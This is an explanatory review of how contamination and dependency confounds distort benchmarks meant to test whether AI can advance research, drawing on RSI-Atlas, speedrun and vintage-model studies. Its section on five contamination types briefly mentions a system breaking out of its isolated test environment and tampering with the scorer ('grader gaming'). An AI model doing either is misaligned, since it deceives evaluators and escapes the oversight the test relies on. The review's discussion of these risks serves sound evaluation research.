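# Contamination and Dependency Confounds in Tests of Whether AI Can Advance a Research Field

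## What these tests try to show and what can distort them

Some tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are meant to measure whether a system can advance a research field. The system may be asked to repeat an advance that people made years ago, match a recent result, or work on an unsolved problem. A good score is supposed to show that the system can produce such advances by itself, but the system may also have scored well because it had read the answer or because someone else had already done the hard part.

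*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic has a policy threshold for when AI progress reaches twice the fastest rate it had previously sustained, plausibly because AI has automated the research. According to Cotra, the company expects that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anyone making such a judgment needs to know whether a high research score reflects research ability.

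### What counts as a research-progress task

A research-progress task asks an AI system to produce a result that advances, or once advanced, a research field. *RSI-Atlas* (2026), a project that turns published papers into such tasks, uses a strict version called the "verified research step", which is an improvement over a specific earlier method. An evaluator confirms the improvement by running the submitted code rather than by reading the system's report. Each task comes from a pair of papers in which the later one cites the earlier one, uses the same benchmark and names a limitation of the earlier method. The test builder gives the system the earlier method and the limitation. The later paper becomes the hidden reference, a known solution that the evaluator withholds and uses only for scoring. Before any system starts, the builder fixes the data, budget, metric and rules, together called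 the frozen protocol.

An invented field makes this easier to picture. Suppose that hydrologists publish five results on forecasting a river's level one day ahead, each of which builds on the last:

- A (2019) forecasts the level from gauges upstream.
- B (2020) adds a term for melting snow, because A fails every spring.
- C (2021) uses B to fill in the readings of gauges that break in storms.
- D (2022) extends C to rivers with no gauges at all, with the help of satellite rain maps.
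- E (2023) adds water releases from dams, a source of error that nobody could see until D had removed larger ones.

A knowledge test on this field might ask what B added to A. Such tests can be very hard. GPQA has 448 graduate-level questions written to resist a web search, and leading models have passed 90% on its most selective subset, as Abram notes in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026). But somebody knew every answer before the test began. In a replication task, the system gets paper B and must reproduce its numbers, as PaperBench requires for 20 machine-learning papers. Replication takes skill in coding and experiment, but the paper supplies the idea. In a research-progress task, the system gets A, its data and the spring failures, but not paper B. Any method that forecasts better under the frozen protocol counts, whether or not it uses snow.

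This freedom makes the task more like research but its score harder to interpret. In the 20-task pilot of *RSI-Atlas*, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra improved on the starting method in 12 tasks and Anthropic's Opus 5 in 10. Six of the counted improvements used the same approach as the hidden paper. A system could reach that approach by working it out or by remembering it, and the improved metric would look the same either way.

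### The dilemma between solved and unsolved problems

Abram points out that if a system with web access is given a solved problem, such as proving the no-cloning theorem in quantum mechanics, the test will probably measure how well it retrieves and combines existing text. Choosing an unsolved problem might avoid this ambiguity, but Abram notes that there may then be no correct answer to check the system's work against.

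Abram adds that a well-built research assistant should look up a solution that exists. So retrieving a published proof is a fault only when the tester claims to measure something else, such as discovery. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) similarly argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that earlier access to an answer becomes contamination when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the capability the tester claims to measure.

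Evaluators can still grade some work on unsolved problems. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody had before, and an evaluator can measure whether a new method lowers an error. Abram recommends program-generated problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify, and whose difficulty a tester can raise gradually. Much of science doesn't fit that description. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had scientists propose 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, mostly their own, and list the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. An automated judge then graded 135 AI-written papers against those conditions, and none met them all. The conditions serve as a minimum standard in place of a known answer, so the result depends on how well the scientists chose them and how well the judge applied them.

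Problems labeled "unsolved" may already have published solutions. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, which a public website tracks. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. "Open" there means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one. Problem 397 was listed as open until it turned out to be an exercise from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Other parts of mathematics look similar. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes an AI pipeline that worked on open questions in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. Of its 709 active solution files, 140 concerned questions that the literature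 had already answered, and another 116 concerned questions whose answers the literature implied. Together these make up 36% of the files, and the true share may be higher because the literature searches were not exhaustive.

### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the approximate date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Testers might get around the dilemma by using problems that were solved too recently for the model to have read the solution. A post-cutoff task is one whose answer first became public after the tested model's cutoff.

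Cutoff dates are only approximate, which causes a lot of trouble. Developers publish them to tell users when a model's answers may be stale, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against treating them as guarantees. The date may cover only the main body of training text and not data collected later, such as users' ratings of answers, which can contain traces of newer events.

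Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured the gap between stated cutoff and actual knowledge for ten models. For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts made public that month. The models answered without web access. Accuracy typically starts on a high plateau, declines, and levels off on a low one. The measured boundary is the first month on the low plateau. OpenAI states a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6-Astra, but the measured boundary is June. GPT-5.6-Sol has a stated cutoff of 16 February and the same June boundary, four months later. According to OpenAI's disclosures, some of Astra's training data was collected no later than 6 August.

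Anthropic states that Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge up to February 2025 and training data up to July 2025. The measured boundary matched February. A test builder who took February as the safe date would therefore draw tasks from five months that the training data partly covers. Li and colleagues found no stated cutoff for the four Qwen models in the comparison. The measured boundary is also limited because it comes from financial trivia, not research papers, and a model can still hold individual facts from the months after it.

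Asking a model for its training cutoff is less reliable than using the developer's stated date. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of January 2025 according to the developer and April 2024 according to the model, while dated questions put breaks in its knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. Paleka and colleagues point out that only the release date is a strict bound on how recent a model's knowledge can be. Even this bound fails if the developer later adds news to the instructions the model receives with every conversation.

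### Five types of contamination

Contamination is answer information that reaches a system by a route other than the ability under test. Angulo and colleagues divide it into five types according to the safeguard each one gets past, though test builders often treat it as a single problem that a private test set solves. Four of the types are forms of training exposure, and they differ in whether the model's training data contains the test item, the evidence behind the item, the outcome that later settled it, or only the general pattern it follows. The fifth is run-time contamination, which a system picks up during the test.

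In *direct* contamination, the test item itself is in the training data. For example, someone uploads the task about result B, including its hidden reference, to a public code repository, and the next web crawl collects it. Paraphrases and translations also count if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. They are harder to catch. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters reached the level of the much larger GPT-4 after training on reworded test items, which the usual filters for overlapping text miss.

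Keeping a test set private does not prevent *derivative* contamination, in which the task never leaked but the material behind it is in the training data. Paper B has been on the web since 2020, and a model trained on it can suggest a snow term even if the test was never in its training data. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark that is contaminated from the day of its creation because its builders worked from published case reports. Research-progress tasks drawn from the literature usually have this problem, since the hidden reference is a published paper. The remedies are to control where the source material comes from, or to write items whose answer no single source states.

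Controlling the sources does not prevent *temporal* contamination. Suppose the builder writes a new task using only documents from 2019 or earlier, none of which mentions snow. A model trained in 2025 has still been trained on what was found later. In an example from Angulo and colleagues, a system has to predict from old evidence which gene causes a disease, but its training data includes the later discovery. By this logic, exposure to paper B is derivative if the builder wrote the task from B, but temporal if the builder worked only from A, because B is then the outcome. The safeguard is to use questions that were still unresolved at the model's training cutoff.

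Post-cutoff tasks remain open to *distributional* contamination, in which the item and its answer are new but follow a template that appears thousands of times in the training data. For example, forecasting papers routinely add seasonal terms, so a model that is told a method fails in spring may propose one without examining the river. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence from mathematical word problems, where models that score highly on newly written problems often fail when the names or numbers are changed or an irrelevant clause is added. Their check is to choose a set of such harmless changes before scoring and to report the score with and without them. In research, this type of contamination is more debatable than the others because knowing which standard approaches to try is a good part of a researcher's skill. Angulo and colleagues set no universal threshold for it, and the appropriate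 threshold depends on what the tester claims to measure.

In *acquired* contamination, the system obtains the answer during the test, so precautions about training data don't help. A web search might turn up paper B, or the code that the builder supplied for A might include its version history, with the snow term in a later entry. In the extreme case, the system breaks out of the isolated environment where the evaluator put it. Even a newly written task can have its answer online the same day. Acquired contamination depends on the particular run, model and set-up, so the makers of a benchmark can't certify in advance that it won't happen. Angulo and colleagues therefore attach their disclosure form to each reported score. They treat tampering with the scorer as a separate fault, grader gaming, because it changes how an answer is scored, not what information the system has about it.

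A private test set stops only direct contamination because secrecy controls only copies of the test item. It has no effect on Paper B, the textbooks that came after it, the habits of the wider literature or live web search.

### Four kinds of dependency

A score can mislead even if no answers leaked to the system. A dependency confound is a distortion that arises when the score does not account for a result's dependence on earlier results, later knowledge, other test items or other people's work. This report introduces the term and the grouping into four for problems that papers describe separately.

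*Reliance on earlier results* can change a system's score. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of making any one of the four steps from A to E when it starts from the correct previous result, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. A test that supplies the published predecessor every time will report a success rate of about 80%. If the test supplies only A and has the system build on its own output, the system will reach E in about 41% of runs (0.8⁴). Readers can't tell from a score alone whether it measures success on single steps or on the whole sequence.

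Published results also depend on the conditions under which they were measured. *RSI-Atlas* found that in two tasks on statistical density estimation, the starting models beat the last paper in their chain when run under the task's budget. An agent could therefore surpass the last published result just by running the model it was given, so the builder has to remeasure both starting points and references under the frozen protocol.

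*Help from later knowledge* enters through the person who writes the test. In 2019, A had many weaknesses, and nobody knew which was both important and fixable. Someone writing the test in 2026 knows that it was the spring failures and puts them in the task. *RSI-Atlas* does this by design, taking the limitation from the later paper when that paper states one. This is a reasonable choice, but it narrows the claim, because a system that succeeds has shown that it can solve a good problem that someone else chose.

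The existence of a task can reveal part of its answer, since test builders rarely make tasks from research that led nowhere. Paleka and colleagues give an example from forecasting, in which a test in 2025 reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the testers already have the answer can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set needed no forecasting for similar reasons, and that at least 10% in another were trivial.

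*Links between test items* arise whenever a builder cuts several tasks from one chain. The task for C has to describe B as its starting point, so a system that sees the C task first, or keeps notes from one task to the next, has the answer to the B task. Separate sessions prevent this, but the items remain related because a system that understands snowmelt well has an advantage on B and everything after it. The five results are therefore not five independent measurements. Paleka and colleagues show how much such links can affect a score. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depend on who won the presidential election. A forecaster in 2023 who picks a winner and answers every question accordingly will appear highly accurate about half the time, and has a better chance of topping the ranking than a careful forecaster does.

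The last kind is *reliance on other people's work*. Suppose an agent arrives at E using a table of dam releases that a hydrologist spent a month cleaning, or after an operator suggested looking at dams. The forecast is better, but it is unclear how much of the improvement to credit to the agent. In the *RSI-Atlas* pilot, Opus 5 improved on the starting point in two further tasks after the operators repaired its code, so its count of improved tasks is 10 or 12, depending on who gets credit for the repairs. The project reports the two separately. In forecasting, Paleka and colleagues describe models that may do as well as human forecasters because they could copy the humans' forecasts.

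Mathematicians keep a public register that classifies AI work on the Erdős problems case by case. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes its separate headings for standalone AI results, results for which comparable literature was found afterwards, results that build on literature known beforehand, collaborations with people, and literature searches. Collaborations and literature searches both outnumber the standalone results. A single count of problems "solved with AI" would combine all of these.

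Contamination and dependency can overlap. When the C task reveals B, a link between items has caused acquired contamination of the B task. It still helps to distinguish the two because they need different repairs. The builder addresses contamination by closing the channel it came through. A dependency often can't be removed, since research always builds on something. In that case, the tester has to state what the system was given and limit the claim to match.

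### Where the problems come from

A test builder first chooses where the problems come from, and that choice largely determines which distortion will be worst. In the table below, "fixed historical window" means a closed past period of a field's work that supplies all the tasks.

| Source of problems | What the evaluator scores against | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed historical window | Later papers from the same period | Training exposure: the model has read the answers |
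| Published after the cutoff | A recent paper | The model's real cutoff is later than the stated one |
| Solved but unpublished | The authors' own results or judgment | Parts of the answer may already be public |
| Unsolved | A proof checker, a metric or experts' conditions | There is no answer key, and the problem may turn out to be solved |

*Vintage models*, language models trained only on text written before a chosen historical date, exist partly to deal with the risk in the top row. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on problems with unpublished solutions. It took its questions from submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and had the original authors review what the agents wrote. For unsolved problems, someone has to check that a result is new. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable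 research systems and found that only 38% reported any method for verifying novelty.

Scores from different rows are hard to compare. A model that does better on tasks from 2021 than on tasks from last month may have read the older answers, or the older tasks may be easier, since papers from different months differ in topic and difficulty, as Abram cautions. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents rediscover published findings, tried to separate these explanations by comparing tasks from before and after each model's cutoff within the same difficulty level. It found no systematic advantage on the older tasks. This is mildly reassuring, but only for this benchmark, where agents must also write and run code to reach the finding. Such a null result is stronger evidence when accompanied by a positive control, a planted case with a known answer that tests whether the method detects what it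 should.

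## Building tasks from a fixed historical period

A builder can take every task from a fixed period of a field's history, such as results A to E in the river example. Each task then has at least one known solution, which the builder can run to measure its quality. The results are ordered, so the builder can set single steps or ask a system to work through the whole sequence. Later publications don't change the set, so models released years apart can attempt the same tasks.

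A fixed historical period can also show how fast people made progress, which gives testers a rate to compare an agent against. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time on fixed hardware. Its record fell from the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Testers can use such figures to check whether an agent improved on a record faster or more cheaply than people did. But a list of dated records favors the agent, because it leaves out people who tried other approaches and failed.

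The main drawback of using a fixed historical period is that models' exposure to the material grows with each generation. Newer models train on the original papers, on the tutorials, reimplementations and textbooks that follow, and eventually perhaps on the benchmark itself. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a fixed public set of software engineering tasks, in August 2024. By February 2026 it had abandoned the benchmark because of training leakage and flawed tests, as *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains. Testers can measure the exposure, as FIRE-Bench tried to do, or test models trained only on old text.

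The other cost is hindsight. Tasks from the past are problems that somebody solved, and a researcher at the time had no such assurance.

### How RSI-Atlas turns papers into tasks

*RSI-Atlas* has the most detailed procedure for building tasks from a fixed historical period. It starts with a map of 7,317 machine-learning papers with public code, most of them from 2019 to 2025. It then groups papers that measure the same thing on shared data and traces the citations within each group, which gives 1,236 chains of papers.

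A citation shows only that the later authors knew the earlier paper. In a chain used for tasks, each paper must therefore cite the one before it directly, and all the papers must evaluate the same task on the same dataset. One chain runs through six papers on density estimation, from the MAF method (2017) to the LRS method (2020). In density estimation, a model learns how probable different data points are, and in this chain the data are measurements from MiniBooNE, a particle physics experiment. Models are scored by their negative log-likelihood (NLL) on data they haven't seen, and lower is better.

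Next, the builder looks in the later paper for a limitation it attributes to earlier work, and records the passage and page. An experiment must be able to show the limitation, so a remark that a method "leaves room for improvement" doesn't qualify. In the MiniBooNE "capacity" task, the starting model can transform its variables only by shifting and scaling them. NAF, a later method in the chain, permits more flexible transformations and serves as the hidden reference. For several other tasks, the builders wrote the limitation themselves from the method or its code.

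The starting method also has to run, which can take a lot of work with old research code. The builder fixes each repository at one version, packages it with the software it needs, and completes a short run on real data. For one chain of eleven papers on image models, the package fixed the versions of 117 software dependencies.

Under the design, the builder then freezes the protocol, including the starting weights, the random seeds and the rules for failed runs. The builder runs the starting method and the reference under this protocol before any agent sees the task. These runs show whether the limitation appears at all, whether the reference fits the budget, and how much results vary by chance. If the limitation doesn't appear, the builder revises the task, drops it, or turns it into a test of whether the limitation is real.

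The builder splits the task into a public package for the agent and a private one that holds the reference, the held-out labels and the scoring program. Before release, the builder checks the public text for the later paper's title, authors, method name and repository, and for hints about its solution.

Finally, an evaluator runs the submitted code and a separate program computes the score. In the pilot, running the code exposed a failure that someone reading it could easily have missed. Opus 5 had written a faster routine for part of an image model called Swin, but the routine's self-check failed on every input and the program silently reverted to the original code. The agent could not run code on that task, so it had no way to detect the failure.

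### Results of the 20-task pilot

The pilot drew 20 tasks from six chains, which covered density estimation, learning on graphs, dividing videos into actions, compressing language models, learning from few labels, and image models. The team had built these chains before it made the large map, so the pilot tests the task procedure but not the automated search for chains. The agents could run a limited number of training jobs on two of the chains, and on the other four they wrote code without running it.

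A submission counted as an improvement if it satisfied the task's constraints and beat the starting value by more than the task's threshold, which was 1% by default. The table splits *RSI-Atlas*'s results by the goal of the task and, where the goal was a better method, by how much the reference improved on the starting value.

| Kind of task | GPT-6-Astra | Opus 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper method | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9, plus 2 after repairs | 16 of 18 |
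| Better method, reference more than 10% better | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Better method, reference less than 4% better | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Better method, reference equal to start | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Better method, start measured under another protocol | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| All tasks | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20, plus 2 after repairs | 24 of 40 |

In the efficiency tasks, agents had to reduce time, memory or model size while keeping quality about the same. It helped that nobody had optimized most of the starting programs for the quantity they had to reduce, and that in most of these tasks an exact check could settle whether a faster version was still correct. One task was to speed up building a graph that links each of 50,000 data points to its nearest neighbors. GPT-6-Astra built the same graph 8 times as fast as the starting code and Opus 5 built it 95 times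 as fast, largely by moving the search to a graphics processor. This is useful work, but the technique is standard in engineering.

On the better-method tasks, 8 of the 18 comparable submissions improved on the starting method, nearly all of them on tasks where the published step was large. Of the six submissions that failed on small steps, five did worse than the starting method. Only the sixth, by GPT-6-Astra on a video task, failed because its gain was below the threshold. It reached 84.37 from a start of 83.81, a little over half of the way to the reference at 84.81.

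In one task, the later paper improves only slightly on Wanda, a method that shrinks a language model by removing some of its weights. Under the task's protocol, it lowers the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.705 to 10.678. Opus 5 reduced the error within each layer by 20.7%, but perplexity rose to 12.416. Before the run, Opus 5 had listed this outcome as one that would refute its idea.

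These patterns are suggestive at best, because each agent has one scored result per task and the team grouped the tasks by step size only after the runs. The team plans to test the grouping on tasks fixed in advance. If it holds, builders will have to screen tasks carefully. A small published step often means that the stated limitation hardly matters under the protocol, which is a sensible reason to drop a task. But dropping the three small-step tasks from this pilot would have raised the success rate on better methods from 8 of 18 to 8 of 12, with no change in the agents.

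### Choosing problems known to be solvable

Screening also adds to what the agent can infer from being given the task. Because the builder has checked that the reference fits the budget, an agent can assume that a solution exists and that it doesn't need much computing. In 2017, researchers working on density models didn't know whether a more flexible transformation would be worth the added effort. In the capacity task, the agent has to test this. Both agents did very well, with NLLs of 16.11 and 16.68 against 18.53 for NAF, but they already knew from the task which direction to try.

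Two language-model tasks come closer to a researcher's position, because the reference was the starting method's result and the builders had no later solution. In one, Opus 5 lowered the perplexity of a compressed model from 7.892 to 7.424. The other three submissions did not improve on the starting method. Four submissions are too few to estimate a success rate, but tasks of this kind are worth including deliberately. If a builder mixes them with solved problems and doesn't label them, an agent can no longer assume that every task it is given has a solution.

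*RSI-Atlas* also has a claim-verification mode, in which the agent investigates whether a stated limitation is real and can succeed by showing that it isn't. Recognizing unpromising problems is a large part of research, and this option would reward it. The pilot made little use of the option, because its three claim-verification tasks also asked the agent to reduce a cost and the headline results count that reduction.

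### What hiding the paper leaves open

Withholding the later paper doesn't remove it from the model's training data, so the default mode of *RSI-Atlas* accepts an improvement reached by any route, including recall. GPT-6-Astra was probably trained on many of the later papers, since the newest papers in the pilot's chains appeared in 2025 and OpenAI gives the model's cutoff as April 2026.

Of the 24 counted improvements, 6 used the same approach as the reference. Four of these used the task's original method or an implementation the builders had prepared, such as recording a sequence of GPU operations and replaying it. The other two used the hidden paper's method. On an inversion task from the MiniBooNE chain, Opus 5 used the kind of spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) that defines the later method NSF.

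The second case involved training an image classifier with only 40 labeled images. GPT-6-Astra had the classifier guess labels for the unlabeled images, kept guesses with a confidence above 0.95, and used seven times as many unlabeled images per step as labeled ones. FixMatch, the hidden paper, uses the same recipe. A capable researcher might arrive at the general idea independently, but the identical threshold and ratio make recall more likely. The submission still reached only 34.23% accuracy, against 92.99% for FixMatch, so knowing the recipe was not enough to come close to the paper's result.

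The other 18 improvements may also depend partly on recall. An agent may remember a method from outside the chain, or one that appeared years after the reference, and a comparison with a single hidden paper would not detect this. *RSI-Atlas* proposes recording beside each score whether the route is new, which is helpful but requires a search of the wider literature.

The project would also record whether the agent's own experiments support its explanation of an improvement. On the two chains where agents could run an ablation, a test that removes or replaces the proposed change, ablations contradicted the explanation for 3 of 12 improvements. In one case, Opus 5 lowered the NLL from 25.30 to 18.50 with a model built around splines, then found and reported that its version without splines did better. The improvement was real, but a researcher who built on the stated explanation would have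 started from a mistaken premise.

### The gap-closed score

Counting improvements treats a tiny step and a large one alike. A gap-closed score instead measures how much of the distance from the starting method to the reference the agent covers:

gap closed = (agent − start) / (reference − start)

If the start scores 70, the reference 78 and the agent 74, the result is 4/8, or 0.5. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

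Subtracting the starting method's score matters because an agent can otherwise score high without improving on that method. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real research problems with the original solutions removed, divides the agent's score by the best published score. In the example, that would give 74/78, or 0.95, which looks like near-success, but the unchanged starting method would get 0.90. Many of the best results in *ResearchGym* are above 0.9 and still below the baseline that the agents were given.

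An error in either reference point distorts the gap-closed score. Suppose the 70 came from the original paper, but the same method scores 76 when the builder reruns it under the frozen protocol, perhaps because the protocol allows more training or newer software helps. The agent's 74 is then two points worse than the program it started with, and its gap-closed score drops from 0.5 to −1, or to 0 if the tester doesn't allow negative scores.

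Rerunning only the start isn't enough either. If the reference falls to 75 under the same protocol, the formula gives (74 − 76)/(75 − 76) = 2. The agent then appears to have made twice as much progress as the reference, even though its method scores lower than both the start and the reference.

This happened in the two MiniBooNE tasks whose starting model beat LRS, the last paper in the chain. After 1,000 training steps each, the starting model reached an NLL of 16.64 and LRS reached 17.44. In the task that asked for a smaller model, GPT-6-Astra's submission improved the NLL slightly, to 16.52, and the formula would give it −0.14. Opus 5's submission worsened the NLL to 18.32 and would get 2.09. If scores were limited to between 0 and 1, the better model would get 0 and the worse one 1. *RSI-Atlas* left both tasks out of its gap-closed score for this reason.

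The team also defined that score after the runs, which affected the comparison between agents. On the three remaining MiniBooNE tasks, GPT-6-Astra averages 88.3 and Opus 5 averages 98.3 under the original scoring rules. Adding the gap-closed part changes the averages to 72.0 and 90.9, which widens Opus 5's lead from about 10 points to 19. The newer formula may be preferable, but the scoring formula should be set in the frozen protocol, before anyone knows which agent it favors.

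Other values in the pilot had similar problems. In one video task, the starting value of 64.58 came from scoring every frame, while the task scored every second frame, so it is unclear whether the agents' results of about 60 were worse than the start. Timings also varied on the same type of graphics processor. The starting version of one image-model operation took 8.08 milliseconds in one agent's session and 6.62 in the other's. Running the starting method, the reference and the submission under one fixed configuration solves these problems.

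### Recovering records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun makes some of this easier, because every record is a complete program with the same goal. Entrants use one machine with eight H100 processors to train a version of GPT-2, an early language model, until its prediction error on a standard text collection falls to 3.28. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns 21 successive records into 19 tasks, leaving out one step whose gain came entirely from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the programs use. In each task, the agent receives one record's program and tries to match the speed of the next.

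The score, which Zhao and colleagues call the fraction of speedup recovered, is the gap-closed score applied to training times. They reran all the human records on the hardware that the agents used. This matters because a change in how a record is measured can shift its time by more than the record saved. According to the list in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), the 21st record cut the time by 3.5 seconds, from 179.5 to 176. A new timing method and a software update then added 4.8 seconds to the same record, bringing it to 180.8.

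Agents can work without hints or with hints that describe the next record's changes. The hints come in three formats: pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in ordinary language, and a short imitation of a research paper. They add a controlled amount of later knowledge to the task, so the benchmark can measure how much that knowledge helps.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025, each with five methods of searching for improvements. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered between 16% and 26% with only the ordinary-language description, about 40% with pseudocode, and 46% in its best configuration with all three hints. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and broke the program.

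In a further experiment, the agent (o3-mini with all the hints) had to build each record on its own previous attempt instead of the human program. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second, and none of the third. When it had the real predecessor, it had recovered 60% of the second. The decline may be partly because the hints describe changes to the human program, which the agent's version no longer resembles. The result still shows how much a test can depend on supplying a correct predecessor each time. The tasks also need statistics suited to linked items.

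Many of these records were probably public before the models' cutoffs, and Zhao and colleagues raise the possibility that the models memorized them. The low scores limit this concern, because whatever the models remembered wasn't enough to reproduce the records. Possible memorization would make a high score much harder to interpret.

People also made most of their progress on the speedrun by reading the literature. METR (2026) analyzed the origins of the speedrun's improvements up to a total speedup of 31 times. Ideas imported from elsewhere multiplied the speed by 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0 and newly invented ones by 1.6. An agent that applies a published technique to the speedrun is therefore doing what its human competitors did. This becomes a problem when the agent has also read that the technique works in this particular program.

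### What has changed since the speedrun benchmark

Both the competition and the agents have moved well beyond the 2025 benchmark. Brunborg reports cutting the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in October 2026 by supplying the model with hints retrieved from short word sequences. The benchmark includes no records after the 21st, so its references are now far behind the field.

This changes the meaning of a score above 1. Zhao and colleagues suggested that agents which outpace the human records would be a step toward automated discovery. That was reasonable when the last record in the benchmark was close to the best known. A model trained today may have read the programs that came later, because a closed window keeps later publications out of the task set but not out of the training data. If the model started from the 179.5-second program and recalled enough to reach 163 seconds, a time that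 people achieved several records later, its score would be 16.5/3.5, or about 4.7. This would look like a large advance on human work, even though the model had contributed nothing new.

The agents have improved too. METR found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that were credited jointly to an AI agent and a human, and judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a stronger result from May 2026. For two weeks, the company let two coding agents work on a separate track of the competition, where entrants minimize the number of training steps and may change only the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's weights) and a few related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, and both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 reaching 2,930.

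A later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on the optimizer track and reports how much of the gap between the baseline and the human record the models closed. Prime Intellect gives the baseline as 3,290 steps and the human record as 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closes 564 of the 690 steps, or 81.7%. Opus 5 closed 53.6%.

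The human reference fell by 390 steps between the two reports, from 2,990 to 2,600. Opus 4.7's result of 2,930 steps closes 120% of the gap between the 3,290-step baseline and the human mark in May, but 52% of the gap between that baseline and the later record. Set-up also affects results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the two agents that beat 2,990 steps in May, but its best result in the later comparison, after about a day of work, was 3,234.

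## Testing models trained only on old text

A tester can train a model that never saw a paper, instead of hiding the paper from a model that has already read it. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested training a language model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis regards this as a test of general AI, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article by Zhang Jiaxin of China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*. In May, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed a more general test of whether AI systems can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

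In principle, a vintage model avoids direct, derivative and temporal contamination, because its training data doesn't contain the test item, the paper behind it, or anything written later. The tester still has a known answer to score against. In practice, some later text has always leaked into the training data, and the models are weak.

### Three vintage models

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In April 2026, they believed it was the largest model of its kind. They chose the cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

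Talkie has a "modern twin", a model built with the same architecture and the same amount of computing but trained on web text. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Without the twin, it would have been impossible to tell how much of Talkie's low score came from its small size and how much from its old text.

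Computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930, is the closest thing to a discovery test in the April report. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few example Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. The builders think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model with 100 attempts could also reach that answer by trying small variations on the example.

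In a project called Machina Mirabilis, independent researcher Michael Hla tested a model on physics directly. The model had 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration. Zhang reports that the model once described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, and its answers tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics texts without showing how the phenomena were related.

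Even the good answer is hard to judge without knowing which version of the model produced it. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model's 22 billion training tokens include some text from after 1900, and Hla trained a separate base model without it. Another version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, had extra training on physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that matter emits energy in discrete amounts, so those texts may already have contained half of the idea. Hla has also released a model with a later cutoff, which *GPT-1905* describes as covering Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. That model is a clearer starting point for a relativity test, because its description specifies which earlier work it was given.

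The prompts also rely on hindsight. Hla could choose the photoelectric effect because it later proved important, and the elevator prompt reveals even more, since it was one of Einstein's own steps toward general relativity. A clean corpus keeps the answer out of the training data, but the prompts can still hint at it.

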